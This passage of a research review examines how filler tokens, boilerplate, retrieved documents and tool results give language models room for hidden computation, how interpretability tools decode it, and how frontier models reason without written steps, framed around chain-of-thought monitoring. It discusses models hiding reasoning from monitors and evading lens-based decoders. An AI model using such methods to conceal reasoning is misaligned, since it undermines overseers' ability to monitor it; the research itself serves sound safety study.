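Pre-caching also makes filler useful. Predicting the next dot in a row takes almost no computation, so any serious computation at a dot must help predict a later token. Wu and colleagues found evidence on multiplication that pre-caching is responsible for the computation at filler tokens, and they suggest that myopic models may be unable to use filler.

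### Boilerplate below the question

Some standard text comes after the question, such as an email signature, a confidentiality notice or a paragraph of formatting rules. Greenblatt tested a similar case by adding 300 words of lorem ipsum, a Latin-like placeholder text, after each competition problem. Opus 4.5's score rose from 45% to 51%, as much as it did when counting numbers were added instead.

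Lorem ipsum looks like prose but contains no instructions or facts to distract the model. A real confidentiality notice might distract the model and so help less, or it might make the model more cautious and change its answer. Still, the result makes it plausible that a strong model could use ordinary boilerplate in this position.

Even a prompt with no added text usually has a few positions of this kind. Greenblatt notes that the prompts contained a small number of filler-like tokens by default, so the model had some extra positions even when it was scored "without filler".

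### Random documents in retrieval

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents and adds the results to the prompt. *The Power of Noise* (2024) reported that adding completely unrelated documents could make a model's answers more accurate, which seems similar to the effect of filler.

The study used 10,000 real Google queries and 100-word passages from Wikipedia. Each prompt contained an instruction, then the passages, then the query. One passage, called the gold document, contained the answer. The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the gold document came right before the query and after random passages.

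| Random passages | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 14 | 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.4 | 48.6 | 50.3 | 52.2 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 55.9 |
| MPT 7B | 21.5 | 21.3 | 26.6 | 29.3 | 29.1 | – | – |
| Phi-2 2.7B | 44.4 | 45.9 | 46.1 | 43.1 | 42.6 | – | – |
| Falcon 7B | 43.3 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.5 | 37.0 | – | – |

The widely quoted gain of up to 35% is relative and corresponds to MPT's rise of about eight points from a very low score. Llama 2 gained about two points at best, and it lost eight with a single random passage. Falcon did worse with random passages than without them, at every number tested. When the gold document came first and 14 random passages followed it, Llama 2's score fell to 35.3%.

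These gains can't have come from hidden work on the question, because the passages came before it.

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026), in *The Powerless Noise*, reproduced the results and looked for their cause. The original prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained the answer. The software also cut off every response after 15 tokens. Mazuryk and colleagues replaced the instruction, used each model's normal chat format and allowed responses of up to 100 tokens. This table compares accuracy, in percent, with no random passages and with 14.

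| Model | Original prompt, 0 | Original prompt, 14 | Revised prompt, 0 | Revised prompt, 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 60.9 | 61.0 | 81.3 | 78.9 |
| Llama 3 | 14.6 | 67.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |
| Mistral | 75.9 | 72.4 | 85.7 | 84.4 |
| Falcon3 | 71.3 | 68.6 | 85.7 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 87.1 | 86.8 |

With the revised prompt, random passages slightly lowered every model's score. Under the original prompt, they had raised Llama 3's accuracy by more than 50 points because they made a formatting failure less common. Without them, nearly three-quarters of the model's outputs were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by a copy of the instruction about five tokens.

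When Mazuryk and colleagues gave Llama 2 the chat format and the longer limit but kept the original instruction, adding 14 random passages raised its score from 54.7% to 68.9%. Without the passages, about half of its wrong outputs contained "NO-RES", even though the answer was in the prompt. Removing the NO-RES option raised its score to 81.3% without any random passages.

Some of the effect remained with a second revised instruction. Qwen2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4% as the number of random passages increased, while the other models stayed level or got worse. The replication shows that a large gain from irrelevant text can come from a badly chosen prompt, much as format changes distorted some of the filler results. All of these models are small, so the replication doesn't show how random documents affect a frontier model.

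### Longer prompts usually lower accuracy

Studies of long prompts mostly find that added length hurts performance. In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) made several versions of each reasoning question by adding padding of different lengths and types in different places. Accuracy fell well before the prompts reached the models' maximum length, and in every version of the dataset, though by different amounts. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to do worse on these questions.

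Long prompts can hurt a model's performance even when it can retrieve all the relevant information. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models under this condition on maths, question answering and coding, and found drops of 13.9% to 85%. The drops were similar when the evidence came right before the question, so the distance between them doesn't explain the effect. Asking the model to recite the evidence before solving the problem made the drops smaller, since the model could then work from a short passage near the end of the text.

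More recent reasoning models have the same weakness. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared problems given alone with the same problems given after a long input, as a later turn in a conversation, or as one part of a larger task. In the longer prompts, the models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on average. On a set of olympiad problems, scores fell by 9% for gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking, 12% for Qwen3.5-27B and 15% for Gemini 3 Flash.

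The models' scores fell when they wrote less, which suggests that they hadn't moved the missing reasoning into the extra positions, although a monitor might worry about that. If they did replace the missing steps with hidden computation, it didn't make up for the loss. The results can't rule out some hidden computation, because accuracy might have fallen further without it.

These findings are compatible with the gains from filler. Opus 4.5 got most of its benefit from counting to 30 or 100, while tests of long contexts often add thousands of tokens. A longer prompt gives a model more positions to use, but also more text to search and more ways to lose track of the task. The length at which the harm outweighs the benefit seems to vary by model and task.

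The content of the added text also matters. In *The Power of Noise*, one unrelated passage lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 56.4% to 48.6%, while one on-topic passage without the answer lowered it to 42.8%. Real search results are more like the on-topic passage than like a row of dots.

### Tool results and fetched pages

In the RAG tests above, the documents came before the query, which is a poor place for filler. AI agents usually receive text in the opposite order. A user states a task, and the agent calls a tool that returns a web page, a log file or a program's output. Because this text comes after the task, the model can work on the task at every position in the result.

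Suppose a user asks which of five suppliers is cheapest after delivery costs, and the agent opens a page of 3,000 tokens that consists mostly of menus, cookie notices and unrelated products. In a model with 60 layers, the page adds 180,000 layer computations, and the model could use any of them to compare prices that the agent collected earlier. As with dots, this would add width but almost no serial depth. An agent often decides which pages to open, so it can influence how much of this text it receives.

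None of the studies above measured whether agents use tool results this way. *Reasoning Shift* comes closest because its prompts resemble an agent's cluttered context, but it measures how much models write and how well they do when they can reason in text. Greenblatt, Brauer and colleagues, and Baherwani and colleagues tested immediate answers, but with filler that no tool would return.

A fairly simple test could show directly whether a model uses tool results as room to compute. Researchers could give the model a task with known intermediate steps, insert an irrelevant tool result and require an immediate answer. They would vary the length of the result and compare the model's accuracy with its accuracy when the same text comes before the task. If accuracy rose only when the text came after the task, that would be good evidence that the model was using it to compute. Until someone runs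 such a test, the case for tool results rests on their position and on the gains from lorem ipsum. The evidence on long contexts suggests that many real tool results would do more harm than good.

| Kind of text | Usual position | Can it attend to the question? | Measured effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prompt, immediate answer | After the first copy | Yes | 47 wins and no losses in 70 tests; +13 points on arithmetic for Opus 4.5 | Strong that it helps; moderate on why |
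| Repeated prompt, written reasoning | After the first copy | Yes | 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties in 28 tests | Moderate; older models gained more consistently |
| System prompt | Before the question | No | Little or no gain from artificial filler in this position | Moderate for filler; indirect for real system prompts |
| Signature or legal notice | After the question | Yes | +6 points for Opus 4.5 with lorem ipsum as a stand-in | Moderate for the stand-in; indirect for real notices |
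| Random retrieved documents | Before the question in these tests | No | Gains with the original prompt; losses of 0.2 to 2.6 points with the best revised prompt | Fairly strong, but only for small models |
| Long context | Varies | Only the part after the question | Drops of 13.9% to 85% across five models | Strong that length often hurts |
| Tool results and fetched pages | After the task | Yes | No direct measurement in these studies | Weak; inferred from position and filler tests |

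## What happens inside the model at the empty positions

The vectors inside the network can show, at least in part, whether a model used filler to work on the question, which accuracy scores can't. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability tools for non-experts, distinguishes techniques that only read a model's internal state from techniques that change it and measure the effect on the output. Reading can show that a useful value is present at a filler dot, and changing that value can show whether the answer depends on it.

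Both methods need access to the weights, so outside researchers can apply them only to open-weight models. Brauer and colleagues studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 and found intermediate results at the filler positions. Baherwani and colleagues studied Qwen3-235B and found a case where filler helped even though the filler positions had no access to the question.

### From the question to the filler to the answer

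Attention analysis is the simplest of these tools. For a given position and layer, researchers add up the shares of attention that go to each part of the prompt. Brauer and colleagues did this for DeepSeek V3 on 100 questions per condition, such as what you get by adding 93 to the age at which Mozart died.

Without filler, the position that produces the answer gave 15.8% of its attention to the question at layer 40, where this share was highest. With filler, the share at that layer fell to 3–4%, while the filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100. The filler positions themselves gave 5–12% of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and the later ones gave 19–23% to earlier filler at layer 40. An indirect path through the filler had replaced most of the answer position's direct attention to the question.

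Jang and colleagues published similar attention maps for Gemma 3 4B, including one for a multiple-choice question about the enzyme creatine kinase. The model got it wrong without filler and right with 16 spaces. At layer 23 of 34, the spaces attended strongly to the correct option. This is one example, chosen because filler had changed the answer, and the team didn't intervene on the network to test whether this attention affected the answer.

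Attention shares show where information could flow, but not what the information is.

### Tungsten plus carbon

The logit lens gives a rough reading of the content. At the top of the network, a transformer multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix, called the unembedding, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step to a vector from a lower layer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) gives the formula

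p = softmax(W · LN(h))

where h is the vector at some layer and position, LN is the model's final normalization, W is the unembedding matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the top layer, the vector at a dot should mostly predict the next dot. Halfway up, the same position might score "74" highly.

To answer "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", the model needs two values, 74 and 6, whose sum is 80. Brauer and colleagues applied the lens at every layer and filler position, considered only number tokens, and counted how often the top one was the first value, the second value or the sum. The figures below come from the 244 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with 10 dots. They describe the usual pattern, so individual questions may differ.

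The first value, 74 here, was clearest at the label "Filler:" just before the dots, where it was the top number at layer 50 in 78.7% of questions. The second value, 6, was clearest at one of the dots, where it was the top number at layer 51 in 57.8% of questions. The sum, 80, was clearest at the answer position, where it was the top number at layer 59 in 88.5% of questions.

The two facts therefore appear at different positions but at almost the same depth, as they would if the model looked them up in parallel. The model adds them later. However, these are the layers where each value is easiest to read with the lens, and the model may have computed it earlier in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Finding the sum at layer 59 is also not very surprising, because the model is about to output it.

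Without filler, the sum was again easy to read at the answer position, but the two atomic numbers were weak there and had no places of their own.

The pattern appeared with more than one lens. It also appeared in Kimi K2, with counting numbers as filler, and with 50 dots. Most of this work used versions of the models compressed to 4 bits per weight, so Brauer and colleagues repeated the DeepSeek analysis on the original 8-bit version. The second value's best position moved by four places, and the rest did not change.

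They also tried a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The logit lens assumes that vectors in the middle of the network use the same format as those at the top. The Jacobian lens instead estimates how a small change to a middle vector would alter the model's current and later outputs, averaged over many prompts. On DeepSeek V3 it picked out the same layer and position for all three values, with accuracies within two points of the logit lens.

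Gurnee and colleagues also used their lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose weights are not public. They asked the model to count to five and introspect deeply. While it wrote the five numbers, words such as "halfway", "done" and "consciousness" ranked high in the lens. So a Claude model can also write counting numbers while its internal content is quite different, although the model had no problem to solve in this test.

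### Where wrong answers go wrong

When DeepSeek V3 gave the wrong sum for two atomic numbers, it had usually retrieved both numbers. Brauer and colleagues pooled the readings from all the filler positions and checked the two highest-scoring numbers. These were the two atomic numbers in 55% of wrong answers and 34% of right ones. The sum was among the top two in 2% of wrong answers and 22% of right ones. The atomic numbers rank higher in wrong answers because the sum rarely outranks them. Kimi K2 showed the same difference.

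Part of this contrast is true almost by definition, since a model about to give a wrong answer is unlikely to hold the right sum just before it. The useful finding is that the model still holds 74 and 6, so it fails at adding them.

Models fail differently on questions about capital cities. To answer "Which letter ends the name of the capital of Haryana?", the model first needs the name Chandigarh. Part of the capital's name was among the top two decoded words in 58% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones in DeepSeek V3, and in 58% and 42% in Kimi K2. Some wrong answers therefore occurred because the model never retrieved the city.

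### Moving one question's filler into another

A value that can be read from a vector may still play no part in the answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, calls the logit lens correlational because it shows at most what someone could recover from a vector, not what the model uses.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses particular internal values. Researchers run the model on two prompts, copy those values from one run into the other, and see how the output changes. Brauer and colleagues copied the stored keys and values (the KV cache) in every layer, but only at the filler positions.

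Suppose the donor question is Mozart's age at death plus 93, which is 128, and the target question is the atomic number of silicon plus 93, which is 107. After the transplant, the prompt still contains the silicon question, and only the stored contents of the dots come from the Mozart run. The swap should make 128 more likely if the dots hold Mozart's age, and should make no difference if they hold nothing specific to the question.

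Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the donor's answer rose from 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. In 13% of cases it came first, so the model answered the donor question instead of the target question. This happened in 22% of the cases where the model had originally got the donor question right and the target question wrong. The effect also appeared when the filler was counting numbers, and with as few as 10 filler tokens. It grew as the filler got longer.

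The rise in rank is evidence of a causal effect because random damage to the cache could have spoiled the target's answer but would not be expected to favour 128. The low rate of full swaps suggests that the answer doesn't depend on the filler alone, and the answer position can still read the original question directly.

The result was similar for systems of equations, where the model has to calculate values instead of recalling them. In 409 pairs with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, the donor's answer rose in rank from 236th to 15th. The transplant changed the model's answer in 35% of cases but produced the donor's answer in only 6%, so when it changed the answer, it usually disrupted the original calculation without replacing it with the donor's.

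Brauer and colleagues ran a finer test of whether the positions picked out by the lens are the ones that affect the answer. They paired questions that share one element, such as tungsten plus carbon (80) and iridium plus carbon (83). Only the first value differs, so anything that moves the answer from 80 towards 83 must carry that value. They used 50 dots, which gave 53 filler positions, and marked each position where the lens showed the value in more than 15% of questions.

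| Value that differs | Positions copied | Number of positions | Rise in donor answer's rank | Full swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | All filler | 53 | 70 places | 7.4% |
| First | Where the lens reads it | 12 | 65 places | 4.4% |
| First | The rest | 41 | 12 places | 0.0% |
| Second | All filler | 53 | 58 places | 2.8% |
| Second | Where the lens reads it | 16 | 49 places | 1.1% |
| Second | The rest | 37 | 12 places | 0.2% |

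Twelve positions accounted for 93% of the effect for the first value, and 16 accounted for 85% for the second. The other positions, which make up most of the filler, contributed little. This result is the best evidence that the lens shows something real about the computation. It also shows that the model keeps the two values separate enough for researchers to change one without changing the other.

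### An ordinary pass with more room

The equations let Brauer and colleagues compare filler with written reasoning. If bec = 50 and cad = 2bec − 21, then computing 2cad − 29 takes the model from 50 through 100, 79 and 158 to 129. They mapped these values in DeepSeek V3 under three conditions, with 500 examples in each.

With no filler, the values all appeared at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same layer order but were spread across the dots. With written reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

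With filler, the model therefore seems to make an ordinary pass through the network with more room, rather than silently work through the steps of the written solution. This fits the theory that dots add width but almost no depth. The chain from 50 to 129 has to fit into the network's 60 or so layers however many dots there are. Brendan Long made the same argument about depth in *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* (2025), and added that some frontier models have over 100 layers, which allows a fair amount of hidden sequential work.

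Long also describes how extra width could shorten a chain. If step two depends on the result of step one, and step one has only a few possible results, the model could carry out step two for all of them at once, at different positions. It would then keep only the version that matches step one's actual result. Nobody has reported this in the filler of a large model.

It's unclear why 25 dots help so much if the chain is the same with or without them. One possibility is that they reduce interference by spreading out values that the answer position would otherwise have to hold in a single vector. Without filler, the separate values were hard to read there on the two-fact questions. Brauer and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they don't yet know which attention heads carry out the relay. They also say that their comparison with written reasoning is visual, covers one task, and doesn't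 prove that the two use different algorithms.

### Decoding the filler without the answer key

All these measurements start from known values. A monitor wouldn't know in advance to look for 74 and 6. A LessWrong post, *Understanding hidden computations in chain of thought*, had asked whether anyone could recover the hidden steps of a small model trained to solve 3SUM with dots. Brauer and colleagues built a procedure for large models that needs no answer key and no training:

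1. Run the model and save its vector at every layer and every filler position. Each vector has about 7,000 numbers.
2. Apply the logit lens in the upper half of the network, from layer 30. For each layer and position, subtract the average result over all the questions, which removes tokens that are always there, such as formatting. Keep the 30 highest-scoring tokens.
3. Add up each token's scores over all layers and positions, and keep the top 50.
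4. Give this list to another language model, the judge, and ask what the first model was working on. The judge doesn't see the question or the answer.

One published list begins with the Chinese word for boron, then "Neptune", "filler" and "93". "5", "Np" and "Californ" appear further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium, symbol Np, is element 93. Their sum is 98, the atomic number of californium, so even the sum seems to appear in the list, as the name of an element.

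The table shows how often, in percent, the procedure found the hidden value on questions that the model answered correctly. For two-fact questions, it had to find both values. "No judge" means the value was among the top two numbers or words on the list. The judges also got two guesses, one for each value on the two-fact questions.

| Task | Model | No judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
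|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two facts added | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts added | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| System of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

The better judge recovered the values in 82–94% of cases, while the raw list contained them in 35–85%. (An earlier version of the paper by Brauer and colleagues gave 80–95% for three of the four tasks.) On one-fact questions, Sonnet's first guess was right 84% of the time, and counting its second guess raised this to 94%.

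The procedure's misses were mostly near misses. On the equations, the target was the middle variable, 79 in the example above. When a different number ranked first, it was usually the next step in the chain (158 in the example), and it was unrelated to the problem in only 5% of these cases.

When the filler was dots, subtracting the average raised Sonnet's score on two-fact questions from 74% to 82%. But the subtraction can remove useful tokens when the filler consists of numbers. With a count to 10 as filler and Haiku as the judge, given ten guesses, it lowered the score from 91% to 79%.

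### How much of this is the judge?

To test whether the judge could guess the values from what such questions usually contain, Brauer and colleagues gave it the list from a different question of the same type. On two-fact questions for DeepSeek V3, Sonnet's score as judge fell from 82% to zero, so the judge needed the right list.

Two further tests changed the list itself. Removing everything but the numbers lowered Sonnet's score on DeepSeek V3 from 82.3% to 36.4%, about the same as using no judge. Keeping the words but replacing the two correct numbers with random ones lowered it to 39.2%. For Kimi K2, the score fell from 90.0% with the full list to 73.1% with only the numbers and 28.2% with the correct numbers replaced.

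Brauer and colleagues conclude that the judge picks from candidates already on the list and uses element names to choose between them. That seems to explain most of the gain. But the judge still finds both values 39% of the time after they have been deleted, so it must be working some of them out, presumably by converting element names to atomic numbers, such as "boron" to 5. This information still comes from the model's filler, but using it requires knowledge of chemistry. On the equations, which had nonsense variable names and random numbers, the judges added almost nothing.

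### Qwen3-235B and the two kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues studied a different model, Qwen3-235B, which had to count the distinct variables in a short piece of code. A list of animals as filler helped a lot on this task, but Fibonacci numbers helped only a little, and the researchers wanted to know why.

Order mattered. Using 50 tokens of animals followed by 50 of Fibonacci numbers worked nearly as well as using animals alone. The reverse order did worse than Fibonacci numbers alone.

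They then copied the vectors at the filler positions from an animal run into a Fibonacci run, one layer at a time. Copying at layer 0 recovered 95% of the difference in accuracy, and copying at layer 30 recovered slightly more than 100%. Copying at layer 60 recovered 40%, and copying at layer 70 or higher, out of 94, slightly lowered accuracy. Copying only one position recovered none of the difference at any layer.

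Baherwani and colleagues take this to mean that the benefit arises in early layers. The layer 0 result is weak evidence for that, because a vector at the bottom of the network encodes little besides its token's identity, so copying it is almost the same as typing the animal names into the prompt. The results at higher layers are more informative. Copying the state at layer 30 gives the full benefit, but by layer 70 it's too late, so the useful information from the filler probably reaches the rest of the network between those layers. The researchers caution that the early vectors might only influence later computation without containing any of it.

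They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the correct answer from a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector. They averaged the vectors over the whole filler and trained a separate probe at each of several layers. Guessing would score 20%.

| Layer | No filler | Animals | Fibonacci |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 15 | 48.7 | 59.3 | 50.0 |
| 30 | 53.3 | 67.3 | 54.0 |
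| 45 | 41.3 | 60.7 | 51.3 |
| 60 | 56.7 | 65.3 | 53.3 |
| 75 | 56.0 | 70.0 | 54.7 |
| 90 | 48.0 | 69.3 | 44.7 |

From layer 15 upwards, the answer was easier to predict from the animal filler than from Fibonacci numbers or from a prompt with no filler. Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have had about 150 examples, which would make each percentage uncertain by roughly four points, but the animal filler's lead is consistent. So Qwen3-235B does gather information about the question at these positions. A probe, like the logit lens, can't show that the model uses this information.

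### When the filler can't see the question

Masking is a blunter intervention, in which researchers block one group of positions from attending to another and leave the rest of the network unchanged. Baherwani and colleagues used masking on four-digit multiplication, a different task from the one they used for patching and probing.

In the test mentioned earlier, Qwen3-235B had no solved examples and kept 3.4 of its 3.6 points of gain when the filler couldn't attend to anything before it. Each filler position could read only itself and earlier filler, so its contents were essentially the same for every problem. The gain that remained therefore didn't come from work on the multiplication at those positions.

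Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may redistribute attention or shift the positions of later tokens. Shi and colleagues proposed something similar for smaller models, but their mechanism can have less effect here because the filler came after the question.

The other masking results are hard to interpret. With 10 solved examples, digits of pi did not improve accuracy (69.8%, compared with 70.3% without filler), so there was no gain for a mask to remove. With random numbers as filler, blocking only the system prompt lowered the score by 1.9 points, while blocking all earlier text, including the system prompt, raised it by 2.0. Effects of this size are probably noise.

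### Do the two papers conflict?

They reach opposite conclusions about what filler does, but they cover different cases. The masking result concerns one task, one model and a gain of under four points. Brauer and colleagues studied other models on other tasks, where some gains were several times larger. In their tests, filler placed before the question gave no benefit. If filler worked through a general effect on attention or positions, it might still have helped there. Qwen3 480B, a larger model from the same family as Qwen3-235B, gained nothing on their addition tasks, so Qwen models may make less use of filler.

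Filler can probably help in at least two ways. It can give a model places to hold and combine intermediate results, and it can change how the model produces its answer in a way that doesn't depend on the question. Both may happen in a single model, since the filler held information about the answer when Qwen3-235B counted variables but needed no access to the question when the model multiplied.

The transplants still leave a gap in the case for hidden computation. They show that DeepSeek V3's answers depend on the contents of the filler when filler is present, but not that this dependence raised the scores. A model might route the question through the dots because they are there, while its scores improve for another reason.

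Applying the mask from Baherwani and colleagues to DeepSeek V3's equations, where filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61%, would settle this. If accuracy fell back to about 31% when the dots couldn't attend to the question, the gain would come from computation at the dots. Neither paper includes this test. Hidden computation is the more likely explanation for that task, because a general effect would have to be very large to account for 30 percentage points and would have to disappear when the filler came before the question. For gains of a few points, either explanation is plausible.

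### What these tools can miss

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks where each hidden step has a name, such as a number, an element or a city. On the two-fact questions, they also told their judge what kind of thing to look for and how many, by asking which two numbers the model was thinking about. A plan or an intention has no single token, but it might still leave related words on the list. Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model they had made prone to write malicious code. However, no one has measured how reliably filler would reveal content of this kind.

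The logit lens also misses anything that doesn't point towards a word in the vocabulary. A model can compute through its pattern of attention, or store information in directions that don't affect the unembedding matrix's output. Switching to a similar lens, such as the Jacobian lens, wouldn't fix this, because it also describes vectors by single tokens. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that most of a model's features lie outside the space this lens can read. Finding nothing with these lenses is therefore only weak evidence that the model computed nothing.

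Developers had not trained the models in these tests to evade this kind of inspection, and researchers chose the filler. A model under pressure to avoid detection might spread its computation over directions that no lens decodes, or make it resemble routine processing. Brauer and colleagues leave open whether a better decoder could still detect that computation.

The procedure also needs many similar questions, because it subtracts their average. For a single unusual prompt, a monitor would have to skip that step or find comparable prompts, and either would reduce accuracy somewhat.

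Outsiders can't run any of these tests on closed models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are among the models with the clearest gains from filler. The evidence about what happens inside these two at the empty positions is by analogy with DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Anthropic and Google have the access needed to test their own models.

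## Reasoning without written steps in frontier models, and tests with a hidden task

Outsiders can measure how hard a problem a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve when it has to answer immediately, even though they can't inspect its internals. This gives a rough estimate of how much reasoning the model could do without writing it down. Repeating the test with filler in the prompt shows how much the filler helps.

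### Forty minutes of competition maths

Researchers express a model's ability to reason without written steps as a length of time. They estimate how long a skilled person would need for each problem, have the model answer with no written working, and fit a curve to its successes and failures. The model's no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) time horizon is the human solving time at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. A model with a 10-minute horizon solves about half of the problems that take a skilled person 10 minutes, though it answers much faster than the person.

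In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra, without writing out a solution, could solve problems that would take a strong maths-competition student about 40 minutes. The highest figure for any model the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

It's unclear how much of the 40 minutes depends on text added to the prompts. Neither the abstract of the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), nor 凤凰网's account mentions filler or repeated questions. If the prompts contained either, the figure would overstate what Astra can do with the question alone; otherwise, it would probably understate what Astra can do with a long prompt.

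The time a human takes also doesn't measure how many steps the network takes. A student spends part of those 40 minutes on slow arithmetic, half-remembered theorems and failed approaches. A model may recall the theorem at once and try several approaches in parallel, so it could solve the same problem with a fairly short chain of dependent steps.

### A second estimate, from 37 benchmarks

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a 2026 post, covers a wider range of tasks, including science, coding, puzzles and strategy. The system prompt told Astra not to plan or use scratch space, and to give the final answer as the first token of its reply. Astra used no hidden reasoning tokens.

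Astra turned out to be too good for the test. It scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few failures to show where its ability runs out. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fitted curve has roughly this form:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here p is the success rate corrected for guessing, t is the time a human takes, h is the horizon and s sets how quickly success falls as t grows. The fit gave h = 2.5 hours and s = 0.28. With these values, Astra would solve about 37% of 16-hour tasks without writing anything down, which is hard to believe.

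To get a more plausible curve, the researchers added 10 imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The horizon fell to 19 minutes, with a 95% interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the benchmarks on which Astra scored near the maximum gave 9 minutes instead. One commenter objected that the researchers needed separate evidence that Astra would fail all the imaginary tasks, since the original curve didn't predict it. The researchers replied that the original curve wasn't informative either, and that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, such as KenKen, where it solved 15%.

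Overall, they think Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes. They also cite an estimate of 30 minutes from the UK institute, based only on maths. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3 minutes on the same suite, but the interval ran from under a minute to about an hour. Scores on individual benchmarks are much clearer evidence that Astra is better at reasoning without written steps.

| Benchmark, answered immediately | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
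|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64% | 89% |
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (abstract patterns) | 28% | 92% |
| Strategic scheming, open-ended | 36% | 85% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

The chained lookups are clearly serial, and Astra made no mistakes even with chains of 10.

The improvement the researchers found when they tested Astra in September 2026 also came sooner than they expected. Using data up to April 2026, they had predicted that no-CoT horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

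A horizon is the task length at which the model fails half the time, and reliability falls slowly as tasks get longer. In the fit that gives a 19-minute horizon, Astra reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about a minute and a half. A hidden plan that needs several such steps to go right would therefore have much less room than the horizon suggests.

### How much filler adds to Astra's score

The horizon estimates in that post come from prompts without filler. The researchers also ran some benchmarks with a line of counting numbers after the question. The table gives the change in percentage points for some of these benchmarks, corrected for guessing.

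| Benchmark | Score without filler | Count to 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 77.1% | +2.1 | +6.5 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Hash | 20.4% | +1.1 | +2.2 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 89.4% | 0.0 | +1.1 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Strategic scheming, numeric | 92.5% | −14.2 | −12.3 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

On competition maths, counting to 500 removed more than half of Astra's errors. The problems seem to come from Greenblatt's collection, where counting to 300 removed only about a tenth of Claude Opus 4.5's errors. Astra also kept improving at filler lengths where Opus 4.5 had nearly levelled off. The newer model's larger gain from filler fits Greenblatt's idea that the ability grows with general capability.

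Even so, most of Astra's ability doesn't depend on filler. Replacing GPT-5.5 with Astra raised the maths score by 38 percentage points, and adding filler raised it by another 12. Percentage points slightly understate the gain from filler, because Astra had less room left to improve. Astra's odds of a correct answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were about five times as high as GPT-5.5's, and filler multiplied them by another 2.5.

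The drop on the 106 scheming questions is odd. Even with so few questions, the losses at the three shortest lengths are too large to be chance, and the researchers don't explain them. An average across benchmarks would hide both this drop and the large gain on maths.

The filler prompts also added a sentence about the filler to the system prompt. A similar sentence made no difference to Opus 4.5 in Greenblatt's tests, but the post has no matching control for Astra. It also has no test in which the filler can't attend to the question, so it can't rule out a general effect like the one Baherwani and colleagues found in Qwen3-235B. Still, a 12-point gain that grows steadily with filler length is more likely to come from computation on the problem.

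### Better pretraining raises no-CoT ability

OpenAI links this kind of ability to how well a model predicts ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity. If the model gave probability p₁ to the first token of a text, p₂ to the second and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log p_N) / N)

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Researchers measure it on the base model, which has been pretrained but not trained further.

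In November 2026, Wang, Pachocki and colleagues reported that lower base-model perplexity and some architecture changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning contains. They call both abilities imperfect proxies for how hard a model is to monitor, but conclude that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

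The link with perplexity makes sense because pretraining is a kind of no-CoT test. Suppose a web page contains the line "38 × 47 = 1,786" and no working. To predict the digits after the equals sign, the model has to do the multiplication inside the network. Text contains many such results without the working behind them, and a model that predicts them better has usually learned to compute more in a single pass.

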